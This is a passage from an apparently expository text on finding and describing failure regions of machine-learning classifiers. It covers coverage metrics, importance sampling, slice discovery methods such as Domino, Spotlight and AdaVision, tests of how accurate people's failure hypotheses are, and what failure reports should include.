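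Coverage is better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues found that it rose with the spread of the test inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of model type and coverage measure, and with a more even balance of classes in 30. *NPC* (2022) tracks paths through a network instead of single units, and reports that its coverage is more strongly linked to an even spread of predicted classes than that of earlier measures. The link was positive in every network with test sets of 500 inputs, but sometimes negative with 100. Testers can use a low score as a sign that their inputs are too much alike, but a high score is poor evidence that the tests have reached the failure regions.

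### The choice of inputs

Every estimate in this section depends on which inputs the tester allows and how likely each one is. If 10% of the e-mails contained invoices instead of 1%, the same spam filter would have an error rate of 0.518%, more than seven times as high. With importance sampling, the tester can correct for such a change by recalculating the weights with the new shares. This requires no new labels, as long as the filter's error rate within each group stays the same.

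Reweighting the samples cannot correct for inputs that the tester never sampled. Testing nine arithmetic templates gives no estimate for a tenth, and a search limited to small changes gives none for larger ones. ATLAS searched for errors only among images that its generators could produce from a limited range of input numbers.

Testers can widen the search space, but they usually need more queries to cover it equally well. They also have to estimate how likely the added inputs are in normal use. A search doesn't measure this, so they need records of the inputs the classifier receives, and those records won't include kinds of input that have never occurred.

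## Describing and reporting failure regions

To act on a failure region, developers need a description of the inputs in it, such as "stop signs partly covered by snow". A slice is a group of inputs that share a property people can describe and on which the classifier makes unusually many errors. Slice discovery methods are programs that look for such groups.

### Grouping, naming and testing

Testers turn a list of errors into a description by grouping similar errors, describing what each group has in common, and collecting new inputs that fit the description to see whether the classifier fails on those too. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, did this with photographs of brooms. They tested ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer that gets about 90% of ImageNet's brooms right.

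They grouped the photographs with Domino, a method from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022). It starts from an embedding of each photograph, a list of numbers that a network computes so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The network here was CLIP, which also computes embeddings for text, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. Domino sorted the broom photographs into 25 groups with similar embeddings and similar results, then kept the five groups in which the predictions differed most from the labels.

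An image-captioning model then wrote a caption for every photograph, and for each group the program chose the caption closest to the group's average embedding. One group's caption was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". To test this caption, Gao and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images, for new photographs that fitted it. ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of them, about the same as its error rate on ImageNet's brooms in general, so the caption did not predict failure even though it described the group correctly.

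The two rates aren't strictly comparable. In the new test, the classifier failed only if it named an object that wasn't in the picture. By that rule, it failed on 1.3% of ordinary photographs of six classes, including brooms. Pictures of women on chairs may therefore be somewhat harder for it than most broom pictures. Five failures in 50 photographs would give a 95% interval of 3% to 22% for the failure rate.

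ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the classifier made about five errors on brooms, spread across five groups. A group with one or two errors has many features, such as a chair, that have nothing to do with why the classifier failed.

### Spotlight and Domino

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, used the tested network's own last layer as the embedding and searched it for a region where the average loss is high. Each input gets a weight

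kᵢ = max(1 − τ × ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the input's embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight, and τ sets how narrow it is. With τ = 0.01, an input at the centre has a weight of 1, one at a distance of 5 has a weight of 0.75, and one at a distance of 10 or more has a weight of 0. The search adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least 2% of the data for images and 5% for text, or the spotlight would shrink onto the few worst inputs.

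On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English consistently classified as negative. Listing the reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because nearly all were labelling mistakes, such as a favourable star rating for a CD that the reviewer called a waste of money. d'Eon and colleagues compared groups by average loss, which doesn't show how often the classifier fails on Spanish reviews. They also warn that a spotlight can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove there are none.

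Domino's grouping takes account of the correct label and the prediction as well as the embedding. To name a group, it scores each candidate phrase as

score = t · (average embedding of the group − average embedding of the class)

where t is the phrase's embedding and the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching numbers. Subtracting the class average removes what all brooms have in common, so that the phrase describes what is special about the group.

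Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks with a known slice where the classifier did badly, for example because they had made one kind of image rare in training. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name for the slice first in 35–41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. Since Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known slices, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the classifier has no such weakness.

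### People guiding the search

AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) has a language model suggest tests for text systems while a person steers it towards failures. AdaVision (Gao et al.) does the same for images. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B and runs the classifier on them. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the embedding of the description with those of up to three earlier pictures, preferably failures, so the results drift towards images that the classifier gets wrong. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try.

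Forty people tried AdaVision and a version without its adaptive features. They found almost twice as many failures with the full tool, and 28 of them found at least one description with eight to ten failures, compared with 16 using the simpler version.

Gao and colleagues then compared 30 AdaVision descriptions with descriptions from Domino, using up to 50 new images for each description. The table shows the average share of these images that each classifier got wrong.

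| Source of the descriptions | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The Domino figures leave out captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object. These made up 62% of the template captions and 33% of the captioning model's. The comparison still gives AdaVision an advantage, because its users could search billions of pictures instead of 50 per class. But the AdaVision users had not seen the new images, and ViT-H/14 also failed on 23% of pictures from Google Image Search that fitted the same descriptions. The users had also never tested ResNet-50, so its high failure rate shows that the descriptions apply to more than one classifier.

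ViT-H/14 still correctly classified more than 70% of the images that matched these descriptions. The descriptions identify inputs with a higher risk of error, and most probably leave out part of the cause.

Gao and colleagues also trained the classifier further on 600 images that matched the descriptions. Its accuracy on new images of the same kinds rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Training on 600 ordinary web photographs of the same classes instead raised accuracy on those new images to 82.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on the descriptions.

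### Whether slices lead people to correct conclusions

Most studies of slice discovery stop once someone can describe a group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, also checked whether the descriptions were true. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in everyday photographs, then formed 60 groups of images using Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, and random selection of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote a total of 180 hypotheses about where they thought the network did badly.

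The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on images of the object in general. They could not judge 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 51% were correct: 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. A developer who acted on a PlaneSpot hypothesis without testing it would have been wrong about half the time.

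How well a hypothesis described its group of images was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses for those methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the methods look for errors, they tend to pick the hardest images of a kind. For example, a group might contain 15 misclassified giraffes standing near zebras even though the network recognises most giraffes near zebras. People also interpreted the same images differently. The three people who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, and three different descriptions for 30%.

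Domino did much better here than in the comparison with AdaVision, probably because people wrote the descriptions and because the network missed between 17% and 42% of the objects in each class, which gave Domino many more errors to group.

A weakness of the test on new images is that the result depends on how the tester finds them. The network recognised 58% of all the broccoli in the test set, but 88% of the broccoli in the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". CLIP seems to rank clear, typical views highest, and these are also easy for the network to recognise. A tester who compares retrieved images with the whole class could therefore reject a correct description, so Johnson and colleagues compared each set of matching images with other images retrieved in the same way.

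### Language models that propose and test descriptions

Newer methods have a language model do more of the interpretation. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) takes the average embedding of the images in a class that the classifier gets right, subtracts the average for those it gets wrong, and retrieves the captions or medical reports closest to the difference. GPT-4o reads these and proposes features the classifier may be relying on. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment. The method then reports the images without a proposed feature as a slice if their error rate is at least 10% higher than the rate for the whole class. CLIP or a similar model identifies which images lack the feature, so its mistakes can make a false hypothesis look true or hide a true one.

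*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which also covers medical images, instead compares images that have a feature with those that don't. This is a clearer test for common features. If a classifier misclassifies 30% of images with a feature and 10% of those without it, and half of the class has the feature, the error rate for the class is 20%. Comparing images that have the feature with the whole class would show a difference of only 10 percentage points, when the difference between images with and without it is 20.

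In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model generates possible failure modes for an object detector, and a vision-language model checks each one against the relevant part of the image. The project also provides a benchmark of real failures that experts have described. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies classifiers of toxic text, people label whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice, and the program uses these labels to find the rest of it.

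Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had GPT-5 mini describe groups of images for a defence research institute. When they damaged photographs of dogs with artificial rain, snow, blur or black bars, the method grouped most of the images by type of damage, and the descriptions were roughly right. It did less well on military vehicles. The classifier was only 44% accurate on a group of 57 images from one low-quality video, but the group's description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". The group was a real weak spot, but nobody could use that description to find more images like it, and it omits the poor quality of the footage.

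### What different descriptions let a reader check

A failure region can also be described without words, and the form determines how someone else can test the claim.

| Form | Example | What a reader can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter range | Faces turned more than halfway to full profile | The failure rate on new simulated faces in the range | May not hold for real photographs |
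| Neighbourhood | Inputs near the centre of a spotlight | Whether a new input lies inside, and how often such inputs fail | Has no meaning in words |
| Verbal rule | "Broccoli on pizza" | The failure rate on matching inputs from any source, for any classifier | People may disagree about what matches |
| Exemplars | A published set of misclassified photographs | Each label and each error | Gives no rule for finding other errors |

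A parameter range is the most exact way to describe a failure region. Ruiz and colleagues left turned faces out of training, in a range that began at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is full profile. Anyone with the simulator can generate new faces on either side of that value and see where the network gets worse.

Neighbourhoods are just as exact but harder to share, because a spotlight's centre is a point in one network's last layer and has no meaning in another network. A reader can also test a region mapped by Gibson and colleagues by checking their statistical model's predictions on new inputs.

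Verbal rules are the easiest to apply elsewhere, but they can be vague. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", which requires a tester to decide what counts as far. They published a labelling guide for their own hypotheses with the images they had accepted, so readers can see how they applied each rule.

Examples are the best evidence that particular errors are real. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* offers a test set and also sorts failures from the 13,000 submitted images into types. A report that gives both examples and a general description of the failures lets readers check individual errors and look for new ones.

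### What a report needs to state

Developers often publish model cards, a form of documentation that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, with separate results for groups such as men and women. These cover only groups that someone has already labelled. A report on failures found by search needs more detail:

- **Search space:** which inputs the search could have reached.
- **Budget and stopping rule:** how many inputs the testers tried and when they stopped. AdaVision's users moved on after eight to ten failures, so the failure rate during their search would have been misleading. Repeating the search also shows how much depends on luck, and Gibson and colleagues ran theirs 30 times.
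- **Access to the model:** whether the search used gradients, probabilities or only labels, which determines who could repeat it.
- **Distinct failures:** how many remain after removing near-copies. AdaVision leaves out any picture whose embedding is too similar to that of one already tested.
- **Valid inputs:** the share that people could label, and the share that kept the intended label.
- **Human agreement:** how many people judged each input and how often they agreed, with intervals.
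- **Other models:** the failure rate of classifiers that the search did not target.

The table compares the 30 descriptions from Gao and colleagues with the results that Alblas and colleagues reported for undamaged dog photographs.

| Item | Gao and colleagues | Alblas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Five billion web images, six classes | 887 photographs, 93 breeds |
| Budget | 20 minutes per class | One pass through the photographs |
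| Access to the model | Predictions, with confidence if available | Predictions |
| Distinct failures | 30 descriptions | Nine groups, one far below average |
| Human checks | Whether each image fits and the answer is wrong | Whether the main words fit the images |
| Human agreement | Not given | Not given |
| New images | 50 per description | None |
| Other models | ResNet-50 | None |

Alblas and colleagues conclude that the dog classifier is less accurate on blurred, low-resolution pictures and cluttered backgrounds. It was right on 90% of all the photographs but only 71% of those in the group with that description. That group has 14 photographs, and the classifier got four wrong. The 95% interval for its accuracy on the group runs from 42% to 92%. If blur and clutter made no difference, a group of 14 would still contain four or more errors about 4% of the time. With nine groups, the chance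 that at least one would have a result this unlikely is about a third.

The conclusion may still be right, since blur makes many classifiers worse. Testing 50 new photographs of the same kind would probably have been enough to check this, because an accuracy of 72% on 50 images has a confidence interval of about 58% to 84%, well below 90%. The study's main purpose was to try out the method, and Alblas and colleagues don't consider it ready for fully automated testing.

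The missing information about human agreement matters less for the results of Gao and colleagues than for the small difference between the two versions of Domino, which a few doubtful images could reverse. For mistakes to explain Gao and colleagues' gap between 28.5% and 1.3%, the people checking the images would have had to misjudge more than a quarter of them.

A bigger problem is that these rates are averages over many descriptions. An average of about 28% could mean that the classifier has a moderate failure rate on all 30 descriptions, or that it fails 80% of the time on ten and only 3% on the other twenty. In the second case, a developer who collected training images for all 30 would waste two-thirds of the effort. To choose which descriptions to collect images for, the developer needs the number of failures and the number of images tested for each one.
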